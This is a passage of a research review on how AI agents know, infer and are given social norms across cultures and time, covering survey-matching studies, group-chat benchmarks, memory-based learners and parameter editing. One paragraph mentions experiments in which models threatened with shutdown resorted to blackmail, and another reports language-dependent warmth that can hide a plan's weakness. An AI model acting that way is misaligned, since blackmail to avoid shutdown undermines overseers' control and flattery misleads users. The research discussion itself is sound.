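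A wider spread is useful only if it matches real differences between societies. The researchers therefore asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's own survey language and in the other three. The extra differences matched the survey better than before for two of the models, but not for the other two. The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia was especially clean because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. An agent may adjust its norms when it hears Arabic, but it cannot infer from the language alone which Arab country the user lives in.

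Models also give overly uniform answers when they write in their own words. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) compared the morals that people drew from stories in 14 language-culture pairs with morals written by models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. The models' morals were close in meaning to the human ones, and human judges preferred them. But they concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values and varied much less from one language to another, which someone reading only one language would have no reason to notice.

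Language can also change how an agent treats the user, regardless of what it knows about norms. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) examined 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its replies expressed. The researchers then combined values that tended to occur together into four scales, controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

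On these scales, Claude's replies expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. They leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

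The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values between conversations. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences between languages. Differences in the amount and type of training text might explain them, but Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms. It is also unclear whether the differences are desirable. Extra warmth might be good manners in Arabic, but if it keeps a user from learning that her plan is weak, the agent serves her worse than it would in English.

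### Placing countries on a map of values

All these comparisons concern a single moment. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) examines whether models also know how a society has changed. It uses the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries about their values since 1981. The study covers 40 countries that took part in at least three of the survey's fourth to seventh waves (about 1999 to 2023).

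Answers to ten of the survey's questions place each country on a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values and reflects attitudes to religion, authority and family. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. As a country's answers change between waves, so does its position on the map.

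The researchers had four models from 2026 answer the same questions on behalf of each population. For a question with a ten-point scale, a model had to state what share of people would choose each point. If it gave the share p₁ for the first point, p₂ for the second and so on, its average answer was:

1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 10 × p₁₀

The researchers asked about each country both without a date and for each year in which it had been surveyed. They asked each question ten times, averaged the results, and converted them into map coordinates by the same procedure they used for the survey, so that they could measure the straight-line distance between a model's position for a country and the country's position in the survey.

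| Model | Distance from latest surveyed position | Average lag behind latest survey | Change captured in ten steadily moving countries | Reversals reproduced, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 years | 56% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 years | 45% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 years | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 years | 68% | 0 |

Without a country name, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the surveyed positions. Naming the country cut this distance by more than half. The models then placed countries fairly well, given that the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The error was smallest for Iran, at 0.09, and largest for Thailand, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst, although there is plenty of text online in their languages. Three of the four models placed countries too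 far towards self-expression.

Models also matched the real spread between countries more closely on this map than in the study of everyday manners. They placed countries significantly closer together than the survey did in only three of the eight combinations of model and dimension. This may be because researchers and journalists have written about the World Values Survey for decades, so the models' training data may include many of its results. Far fewer people have written about the everyday manners in the other study.

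### A picture several years old

Daryani and colleagues tested how up to date the models were on the 36 countries whose values had clearly changed. For each country, they found which survey wave best matched the answers each model had given when no date was specified. The latest wave was the best match for 57% of countries with Gemini and Qwen, 42% with GPT and 36% with Claude. For the rest, an earlier wave matched best, which produced average lags of 4.5 to 7.0 years.

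These figures measure the lag from each country's latest survey, not from today. That survey was in 2017 in Argentina and 2023 in India, so a user in Buenos Aires could get a considerably older picture than the average lag suggests. But the method also exaggerates the lag somewhat, because the closest match can be the latest wave or an earlier one, but never a later one. Any error large enough to change the match therefore counts as a lag, even if the model was wrong for another reason.

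Stating the latest survey year in the question didn't prompt the models to correct their lag. It changed the distance from the surveyed position by less than 0.01 units for every model. A small effect is understandable, because a question without a date also implies the present.

Asking about earlier years shifted the models' answers, usually in the right direction but not far enough. In ten countries, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, values moved steadily in one direction between the first survey and the last, but the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of this change. They also overstated the change in four fairly stable countries, including Russia and the Philippines.

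### The shuffling test

Nearly all 40 countries moved broadly towards secular and self-expression values. A model without information about any particular country could therefore appear accurate by predicting that every society modernises. Daryani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the order of the models' answers.

A country might first become less religious and then, a decade later, more tolerant. On the map, it would move along the first dimension and then along the second. The researchers scored each step a model predicted by the cosine of the angle between it and the real step, which is 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A model that predicted this country's changes correctly would score 1 for both steps. Swapping its two predictions, so that each was compared with the other decade's change, would lower its score to 0. A model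 that predicted steady progress would move the country diagonally both times and score 0.71, and swapping its steps would make no difference. The drop after shuffling therefore shows whether the model's predictions reflect when a country changed.

Shuffling the steps between surveys lowered Gemini's average score by 0.12 and Claude's by 0.09, though the 95% interval for Claude nearly included zero. It made no significant difference for GPT or Qwen. Most countries had taken part only three times, so they had only two steps to swap. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, GPT also showed some signs of capturing the timing of changes. When the researchers left out nine countries for which some questions were missing, only Gemini did. Qwen showed no signs of capturing the timing in any version of the test, although it had captured the most change in the steadily moving countries.

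The models had even more difficulty with India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, where values moved one way and then turned back sharply. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. The four models succeeded in 4 of the 24 model-country pairs: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan. Claude also placed Zimbabwe's turn correctly in 2012, but covered only 19% of the distance.

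An agent that assumes steady progress would be most misleading about such countries. If a user in one of them asked whether her parents' generation was stricter than her own, the agent would probably say yes, even if it wasn't.

### Manners twenty years ago

The map records broad values, and a country can become more secular while its people's views on crying at work stay the same. Eriksson and colleagues tested models on changes in everyday manners over a similar period. They asked four models to rate 120 scenarios in 26 societies, both for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the change in ratings with the change in survey results between those times.

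Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the four models. Its estimates of change had a correlation of 0.46 with the measured changes, and it correctly identified whether a behaviour had become more or less acceptable in 65% of scenarios. The other three models each scored below the 56% that always answering "more acceptable" would have achieved.

Most of what GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 got right concerned headphones, which people now accept in many more places than they used to. When the researchers removed the headphone scenarios, the correlation fell from 0.24 to −0.08 for GPT-5 and from 0.23 to almost zero for Claude. Gemini's fell only to 0.35, so its predictions also captured some other changes. The surveys had different participants, so part of the measured change may come from who took part. Even so, most of these models would give poor answers about whether flirting or arguing in public has become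 less acceptable since 2003.

### From survey answers to advice

A model that estimates survey responses well can produce the right norm when the question names the society and supplies a rating scale, but users rarely provide either. A poor estimate is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the norm but failed to express it as a number. Daryani and colleagues similarly note that a model may have historical knowledge that a date alone doesn't bring out. If a user described her father's office in 1975 in detail, the agent might do better than these tests suggest.

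Knowing a norm also differs from acting on it. *LLM knowledge of social norms* (Häggström, 2025) praises the American study but criticizes a blog post by some of the same researchers for blurring this distinction. People often break norms they know, and Häggström points to experiments in which models threatened with shutdown resorted to blackmail, although they presumably knew that people condemn it. In everyday advice, a model might correctly estimate that people in the user's country disapprove of contradicting a manager in public, yet congratulate her for doing so because she seems proud of it.

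A user who has broken a norm wants to know how people will react, so an adviser needs to predict more than approval. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models overestimate how much people punish and intervene, while the human participants preferred restraint. An agent with this bias could judge the user's remark correctly but still frighten her by warning of reprisals when her colleagues would have let the matter drop.

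Some researchers have begun to examine the advice that models give. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* criticises multiple-choice tests as artificial and compares the solutions that people and models propose for the same dilemma in their own words. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?", and varied the user's country and language across ten countries. It compared the advice with how individualist or collectivist each country is according to the World Values Survey.

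This is closer to what users do, but the score depends on which survey question the researchers matched to each dilemma. National averages are also only a rough guide to any one user, so advice that differs from them may still suit that user.

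## Can an agent infer an unstated norm from a conversation?

The best models tested in 2026 can often work out a group's unstated norm, but mostly when the prompt hints that there may be one. Without a hint, they tend to reply as they would to anyone.

Recalling a norm and inferring one rely on different evidence. A model can recall from its training text that Japanese business meetings are formal. But no training text describes how one particular start-up in Osaka runs its meetings, so the model has to infer that from the messages in the conversation. If they show junior staff teasing the founder, the general norm would mislead it. The useful evidence is what members do and how they react when someone acts differently. Both are ambiguous, since people who dodge a question may be following a rule or may just be busy.

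### Thirty-eight group chats

*LoSoNA* tests a simple case in which a group shows its norm by following it, and a model then writes one message as a member. The researchers selected the benchmark's 38 chats, 22 of them set in workplaces, from chats generated by a language model. Each chat has 20 to 34 messages, but only two or three demonstrate the norm. The last message gives the model an opportunity to follow the norm or break it.

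In one chat between software engineers, someone asks which setting bypasses a cache, and a colleague replies that the project's guide covers it. When others ask about an exam's pass mark and a release time, colleagues point them to a website and a calendar. The model must then reply to someone who asks which category to choose when claiming an education stipend. This group never answers simple factual questions directly, so the model should say where to look. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had received a hint, mentioned the HR wiki. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model with an ordinary prompt, broke the norm by naming a category.

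The models received four different prompts, none of which stated the norm. The ordinary prompt only asked for the next message. The most explicit one added that the conversation might contain a repeated local pattern or norm. Each model answered every chat three times under each prompt, and passed a chat if at least two of the three replies complied with the norm.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told a norm might matter |
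|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Average | 33.2% | 46.1% |

Gemini and Claude Fable 5 account for about four-fifths of the average gain. The other six models' average rose only from 30.3% to 33.8%. Gemini passed 18 of the 24 chats it had failed under the ordinary prompt and still passed all the others.

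The two remaining prompts did not help on average. One told the model to reply only to the latest message (32.6%), and the other asked it to consider the group's tone, relationships and habits (32.2%).

During development, the researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to find earlier messages like the last one and imitate the replies. Scores with such prompts could be nearly perfect, so the chats contain enough evidence of the norm and models can write the required replies. Under an ordinary prompt, models seem not to use the group's past behaviour as a guide to their own.

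### How far to trust the LoSoNA scores

With 38 chats, each chat counts for 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for Claude Fable 5's score with the hint runs from 68% to 92%. Mistral's drop is four chats and could easily be chance. Gemini's gain has an interval of 32 to 63 points, which is too large to be easily explained by chance. Most norms appear in only one or two chats, so the results cannot show which norms are hardest to infer.

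The researchers' screening of the chats also affects the scores. They had an earlier Gemini model answer the last message of each candidate chat without seeing the demonstrations. If the reply already followed the norm, they dropped the chat, because a model could pass it with its default behavior. The 33.2% average is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would offend an ordinary group, whose norms may match that default. The screening may also have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score under the ordinary prompt, leaving it more room to improve.

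Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the LLM judge, so it scored its own replies as well as the other models'. A human checked 100 replies and agreed with the judge on 85. In 12 of the 15 disagreements, the judge had failed a reply that the human passed, so the true scores may be somewhat higher. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score the replies instead, the main pattern stayed the same.

### Recognising a breach

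Newcomers to a group also learn from what happens when someone breaks a norm. To use this evidence, an agent has to recognise which remark broke the norm. Two datasets test the related skill of labelling each turn of a conversation as following or violating a norm.

For *NORMDIAL*, Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write 4,231 dialogues in Chinese and English, based on 133 Chinese and 134 American norms that people had checked. ChatGPT then labelled each turn as adhering to the norm, violating it or irrelevant to it. It found 98.8% of the violations in English and 85.6% of those in Chinese, but only about half of the turns it flagged were real violations. Many false alarms were harmless remarks leading up to the violation. An agent that made this mistake could learn the wrong rule, such as never mentioning a colleague's promotion, when the violation was the joke that followed.

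That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, and its dialogues were invented around known norms. *MINDS* (Sahu, Som and colleagues, 2025) used 31 recorded conversations in which one person spoke only Mandarin or Spanish and the other only English. Human annotators labelled turns by the kind of act, such as a request, an apology or a criticism, and by whether the act followed the relevant norm. A single sentence could follow one norm and violate another. When a speaker demanded that a junior surgeon be fired, the annotators considered the request acceptable but the criticism in it a violation.

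Sahu and colleagues also built Norm-RAG, a system that looks up written descriptions of norms to help a model label each turn. It compares the turn with these descriptions on four features: the speaker's aim, the relationship between the speakers, the wording and the situation. The model then labels the turn and writes a note on what to expect, which it uses for the next turn. Norm-RAG raised Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on the kind of act from 62.3% to 67.9%, and on whether the turn followed the norm from 57.1% to 60.2%. For another model, Phi-4, accuracy on whether the turn followed the norm fell slightly. Because most turns in these conversations followed the norms, a system could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the rare violations.

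Labelling turns is a different task from inferring norms. In both datasets, the norms come from outside the conversation. An agent in an unfamiliar group has no description of the norms, so it has to infer from people's reactions that something was wrong.

*SCENE* tests whether models notice how other members of a simulated chat react when the model breaks a norm. A model repairs the breach if it apologises, retracts the remark or changes its manner within three turns. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 84.3% of its breaches and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7%, while four open models repaired between 57.6% and 71.9%. Across models, direct criticism led to a repair 80.4% of the time and mocking imitation only 61.4%, so models apparently miss ironic disapproval more often.

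*SCENE* also includes pairs of groups with opposite norms. Models followed an informal group's norm about how to address people 99.3% of the time, but a formal group's norm only 64.3%. The high score for the informal group therefore mostly reflects how the models address people by default.

### Learning from repeated refusals

In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) tested whether a model can improve from one conversation to the next. They used norms from existing collections to create 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia.

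In each scenario, a model called the learner wants something from a partner, played by a larger model. The partner knows the local norms but is not allowed to explain them, and refuses the request unless the learner follows them all. In one scenario, the learner plays an orchard manager who wants a long-term freight contract from Stacey, a friendly logistics director in New Zealand. New Zealanders may be casual in meetings but expect people to be direct about business, so Stacey turns the manager down if he takes her relaxed tone as an excuse to be vague.

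An LLM judge then gives the learner a reputation score of 1 if it showed every required norm, 0 if it missed some and −1 if it violated any. Winning or losing the contract does not affect the score, since the learner could also lose it because of a bad sales pitch.

The most successful method was a memory that the learner updates after each conversation:

1. Before a conversation, a program looks for the two most similar settings in memory and retrieves the norms stored with them.
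2. It adds these norms to the learner's prompt.
3. The learner and the partner talk for up to four turns, while a temporary memory keeps the transcript.
4. The judge scores the learner's conduct.
5. The learner reviews the transcript and its score, then writes or revises general rules about what people there expect. If its reputation fell, it has to name the expectation it breached.
6. The program stores the rules with that setting and clears the temporary memory.

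Liu and colleagues write the fifth step as:

N = R(τ, x, Δr)

Here N is the set of norms the learner writes, τ is the transcript, x is the setting and Δr is the change in reputation. R is the learner's reasoning about them. The learner is a frozen model, so it keeps what it learns between conversations only in the text it stores. One norm might be to offer a business card with both hands and to read a card before putting it away.

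The main experiments used learners with two to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Each learner completed three rounds of the same 50 scenarios per country. The table compares each learner's average reputation without help, with a prompt to give one sentence of reasoning before each reply, and with two kinds of memory. The memory scores come from the second and third rounds.

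| Learner | No help | Reasoning before each reply | Memory updated each turn | Memory updated after each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

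Updating the memory after each conversation helped all six learners. The best, Gemma 4 E4B, rose from 0.13 to 0.34 and improved by a similar amount when the conversations were in the local languages. The other kind of memory, which recorded at every turn what the partner seemed to believe and want, made both Llama models worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that frequent updates amplify noise. A single cool reply may mean nothing, and an agent that waits until the conversation ends has more evidence for interpreting it.

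Most of the improvement came by the second round. In a longer run, Gemma 4 E4B averaged 0.21 in the first round and 0.35 in the fifth. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, improved from 0.18 to 0.31 in a separate test, so the method is not limited to tiny models. Liu and colleagues did not test any leading commercial models as learners.

The simulated partners give clearer signals than people do. A real logistics director might refuse because of the price, and a learner could wrongly conclude that it had breached etiquette. The same model played both the partner and the judge, though human reviewers accepted 92% of its verdicts in a sample of 60. The partner also revealed the norm in 8.3% of a sample of successful conversations. Google's Gemini wrote the scenarios, which may have favoured Google's own Gemma models, but other developers' models improved too.

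### New scenarios and reversed norms

In the second and third rounds, the most similar setting in memory was always the same scenario from an earlier round. The rise to 0.34 therefore shows how much a learner gains from dealing with Stacey again, which is easier than dealing with someone new.

To test whether the stored norms helped in new scenarios, Liu and colleagues gave them to the two models that had improved most. Reputation was 0.12 higher for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.06 higher for Qwen3-8B than without memory. Gemma's gain was a little over half its gain on repeated scenarios. Qwen did not improve in the Saudi scenarios, so how well norms transfer depends on both the model and the culture.

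Even in a new scenario, the learner may be recalling norms from training instead of inferring them from the conversation. Stacey's name and the town where she works point to New Zealand, and a refusal might lead the learner to recall training text about New Zealanders. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote 15 scenarios with altered norms that the learner would not have picked up from training text. In one, a rule to respect seniors in all situations became a rule to respect children in all situations, and in another, customers were expected to be rude. The partner was called "Agent 12345" and had no stated culture.

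Without memory, Gemma 4 E4B scored −0.422, as expected from a model following its default manners. With memory, it scored −0.033. The stored norms evidently helped it act against its defaults, but violations still slightly outnumbered full successes. Its scores also rose from round to round, but with so few scenarios the trend was not statistically significant.

### The gap between inferring and acting

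An agent can infer a norm correctly and still fail to follow it. Liu and colleagues tested for this by measuring how close in meaning the learners' stored norms were to the real ones. In the Gemma and Qwen families, smaller and larger learners wrote norms that were about equally close. The researchers conclude that differences in behaviour within a family come from how well models use the norms they have inferred.

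The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. With memory, Gemma 4 E4B behaved much better than the smaller E2B, leading by 0.18 points, but it led by 0.19 points without memory, so the two gained about the same from it. Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower than Qwen3-4B. The measure of closeness is also rough, because two sentences can share a topic but call for different behavior. In a Japanese scenario, the real norm was that the host gives a short speech before business begins. The learner wrote that guests should respect the host's pace instead of taking the initiative, which is related but does not require the host to give a speech.

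Telling the model the norm is a better way to separate its ability to infer a norm from its ability to follow one. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated grid world of cafés and shops. The model being tested is a newcomer running errands among agents who follow an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to leave by. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer has to complete new errands without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When told the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7%, so most of its earlier failures came from not having worked out the rule.

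The results from *LoSoNA* suggest another problem. Its chats contained enough evidence to infer the norm, and two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, used that evidence after only a hint. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for gaps between what models know and what they do: the ability may be missing, the model may have it but not use it unprompted, or the knowledge may not be connected to the choice of action. The second explanation fits how these two models behaved in the group chats.

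Failures to infer and failures to act need different remedies, as *STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues about agents that run simulated businesses. If a model overlooks norms it could infer, the developer might only need to add a sentence to the prompt. If it infers the wrong norm, it needs better evidence or a better way to reason about that evidence. If it states the right norm and then ignores it, more examples of the norm may not help.

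### A norm or a habit?

To infer a group's norms, an agent has to distinguish the behaviors that members care about from those they don't. An agent that copies everything members do can fit in without making this distinction. For example, someone who joins a team should notice that members always credit colleagues for their ideas, but need not adopt one colleague's habit of typing in lower case.

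Wynn and colleagues tested this distinction by having a newcomer debate difficult exam questions with two other agents. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal". When the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates, it largely failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a frontier model. Liu and colleagues had more success with memory, perhaps because their learner turned each transcript into rules before storing it.

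Wynn and colleagues got better results by adding a module that edits the newcomer's message to fit the group. The most reliable version imitated the others' messages without stating the rule. But when individual agents also had harmless habits, such as using a favourite word, the newcomer tended to copy those too, and systems that followed the norm better copied more of them.

The researchers then gave copying a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving some agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer knew about the limit, but with nearly all the systems it answered fewer questions correctly and followed the norm less often. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the modules, both measures fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think they are norms, but they copy less when they have to give something up to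 do it.

*NormGym* reports a more encouraging result. It took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra behaviour that nobody enforced. The model still scored perfectly on six of the rules and never mistook the extra behaviour for the norm. However, these eight rules were the easiest for the model, and the red X in *NormGym* shows exactly who broke a rule and when, whereas the newcomer in the debates received only the words "No response."

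GPT-5.6 Sol made poor use of other agents' behaviour. In one run, it believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without punishment, but revised its belief only after receiving a red X itself. Across the models tested, beliefs improved most after a model's own violations and hardly at all after it watched others comply. Human participants more often reported learning by watching.

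*LoSoNA* provides some evidence that norms and style are separate. Asking models to fit the group's tone and habits did not raise their scores, while mentioning a possible norm did. But every chat in the benchmark ends with a situation where the norm applies. A model that had learned to answer every question by pointing to a manual would pass the engineers' chat, even though it would also respond that way to a personal question from a colleague. Testing for such overuse would require a second ending where the norm does not apply.

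The demonstrations also don't show whether anyone would mind a direct answer. In Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on people's expectations, so the engineers might just share a habit. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) raises the same objection to research on simulated societies, where agents can behave alike for different reasons, and proposes examining the agents' expectations as well as their behaviour. Wynn and colleagues suggest that an agent should consider whether the group would have punished a message without a particular feature.

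An agent advising a user can ask her that question. This matters because such an agent usually knows a group only through one member's account, a situation that none of these experiments covers. Suppose the user who criticised her manager's plan says that her colleagues always open their objections with a joke. The agent could ask whether anyone has objected without one, and how the manager reacted. If he was offended, the joke is probably part of the norm, and she should have used one. If nobody noticed, she doesn't need to open with a joke.

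## How can an agent be given new rules after training?

A user who is asked about her team may state the rule herself: "Here, anyone may criticise a plan in a meeting." The agent then doesn't have to infer the norm, but somebody still has to get the rule into the agent and keep it there. A developer can train the model further, edit some of its parameters, retrieve the rule from a store and add it to the prompt, or write a policy that the model reads whenever it answers.

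| Route | Cost and speed | Whom the rule reaches | What it may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Slowest; needs new examples and computing time | Everyone who uses the model | Other norms, general skills, refusals of unsafe requests |
| Editing parameters | Cheaper than training, but needs access to the weights | Everyone who uses the model | Judgments about other conduct |
| Retrieving norms into the prompt | Immediate once someone has stored the norm | Users whose situation matches the stored entry | Replies for which the program retrieves the wrong norm |
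| Written policy read at the time of use | Immediate; makes every prompt longer | Everyone whose conversation includes the policy | Replies on matters the policy was not meant to cover |

### Three tests and a small example

Researchers who edit facts in language models check whether the edit worked, whether it holds when the question is reworded, and whether it left other facts unchanged. For example, if they edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should answer "Rome" however the question is worded, and it should still place the Louvre in Paris.

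The same tests work for norms. Suppose a developer gives an agent the rule "It is fine to criticise a plan in meetings" for one user's current team, and sends the agent 60 messages before and after adding the rule. A reply is correct if it fits the norms that should hold once the new rule is in force.

| Message | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticising a plan in a meeting, in the rule's own words | 10 | 2 | 9 |
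| The same conduct in other words, such as "I poked holes in my boss's proposal on Monday" | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| Insulting the manager in a meeting | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Criticising a plan at the user's old firm | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Unrelated conduct, such as crying at work | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 35 | 45 |

The total rises from 58% to 75%, but the agent now approves of six insults out of ten, so it has taken a rule about plans as permission to be rude. It also gets six of the twenty reworded messages wrong. A developer who tested only the rule's own wording would have seen nine correct replies out of ten and missed both problems.

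The developer should also test withdrawal. Without the rule, the agent should go back to approving about two of the first ten messages.

### Further training

A model trained mostly on text from before the pandemic may treat working from home as unprofessional. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of how a model can reinforce a norm that people have dropped. They observe that researchers have studied parameter editing and continual learning (repeated rounds of training) extensively for updating facts but very little for updating norms.

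Developers usually teach a model how to behave by training it on people's preferences between replies. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes this as a single pass over a fixed set of preferences. To correct one norm, a developer would have to run the whole process again, which is impractical if norms or regulations keep changing. The survey's alternative is to train on the new preferences while penalising the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. Leaving out an optional term for stored records of past preferences, training then minimises:

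L = L_pref + λR

Here L_pref measures how badly the model meets current preferences, R measures how far it has moved from its earlier behaviour, and λ sets how much that movement counts. A large λ protects the norms that should stay the same, but it also protects the norm the developer wants to replace, because R counts changes to both in the same way.

Further training can change a model's opinions a great deal with few side effects. In *Thomson* (2026), researchers retrained models of two sizes to change their stance on contested geopolitical topics. Scores from a panel of five LLM judges rose by about 75 points out of 100, while general capability stayed within a point of where it started. Refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points. Every other method in the comparison also reduced refusals, and changed the model's stance less. The opinions changed together as a set,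 so these results do not show whether training could reverse one rule of etiquette without changing related rules.

Even if changing the model could give it a new rule, everyone who uses the model would get that rule. That suits a change in a whole society, such as the acceptance of remote work, but not the custom of one team.

### Editing parameters

Parameter editing aims to be more precise. One well-known method, ROME, changes a single layer of the model. If W is the layer's table of weights, the edited table is:

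W′ = W + uvᵀ

The list of numbers v determines which inputs trigger the change, and u determines what the change does to the output. In an edit that makes a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, v responds to the tower's name and u pushes the output towards Rome.

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested whether such methods also work for moral judgments. They had GPT-4 write 1,200 edits, each replacing a common judgment with an unusual one. For example, one edit changes what "cheating on an exam" illustrates from dishonesty to creativity. They chose unusual judgments because they reasoned that a method able to move a model away from ordinary morals could also make the changes people want.

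They compared ROME with four other methods. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusted one layer. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights intact. SERAC stores edits in a memory and uses a classifier to send relevant questions to a second model. IKE puts examples of the edit into the prompt. The first three columns of figures show the share of cases in which the model preferred the new judgment. The last column shows how much the edit changed probabilities in similar cases that it should not have affected.

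| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded | Shift in similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

Nearly every edit worked on its original wording, except with ordinary fine-tuning, but many failed on other wordings. ROME did worst of the specialised methods when the action was reworded. Ripa and Davies had tied each edit to the phrase for the action, so a rewording such as "bending the rules during an exam" lacked the words that triggered it. This is a serious weakness for norms, because users describe the same conduct in many ways. LoRA did best overall, and a developer can easily withdraw a rule by removing or replacing LoRA's add-on.

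The tiny shifts in similar cases offer limited reassurance. Ripa and Davies concede that their prompts and measure for this test were limited. They ran these experiments on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, and scored a single judgment word rather than advice, so a model that completes a sentence with "creativity" might still tell a student not to cheat.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found much wider side effects. They define a successful edit as one that produces the new behaviour where intended and leaves the model's output unchanged for every other input. They made single edits to models and tested the edited models on other moral scenarios, including some from Social Chemistry 101. One edit could raise or lower a model's moral accuracy across many unrelated scenarios, which their definition rules out. Methods that changed the weights had the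 strongest effects, and edits placed in the prompt had weaker ones.

The two results are compatible, because Ripa and Davies looked for small changes in the probability of a word, while Huang and colleagues looked at verdicts in newer models. Huang and colleagues also edited judgments about plainly good or bad conduct, so an edit about when to open a gift might spread less, but a developer would need to test neighbouring norms to find out.

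Editing has another limit when a norm applies only in some cultures. Taarof, for example, applies to a passenger in Iran but not to one in Canada. *CrossCult-KIBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that also process images, points out that standard editing mainly replaces one fact with another and does not add responses that depend on culture. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also examines cultural edits in such models.

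### How well do models apply a rule in the prompt?

The simplest way is to put the rule in the prompt, either by writing it there directly or by having a program retrieve it. Zhang and colleagues gave their frozen responder its norms this way. This changes no weights and can be done for a single user, but it depends on the model applying the rule.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The norms came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work based on interviews with members of each community, and GPT-4 turned them into stories that name no country. Each story ends with a question about whether a character's action was acceptable. The answer is "yes" if the character followed the norm, "no" if the character broke it, and "neither" if the norm is irrelevant to the story.

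In one story, Sarah eats with her left hand. The model receives one of three hints:

- the country, India;
- the country and a general value, "hygiene in dining";
- the rule of thumb itself, which is to avoid eating with the left hand.

When the prompt includes the rule, the model only has to compare the rule with the story and needs no cultural knowledge. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

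| Hint | Best models of 2024 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | not tested |
| Country and value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Rule of thumb | GPT-4 87.6%, Mistral-7B-Instruct 81.8%, Llama-2-70B 71.3% | 95.6% |

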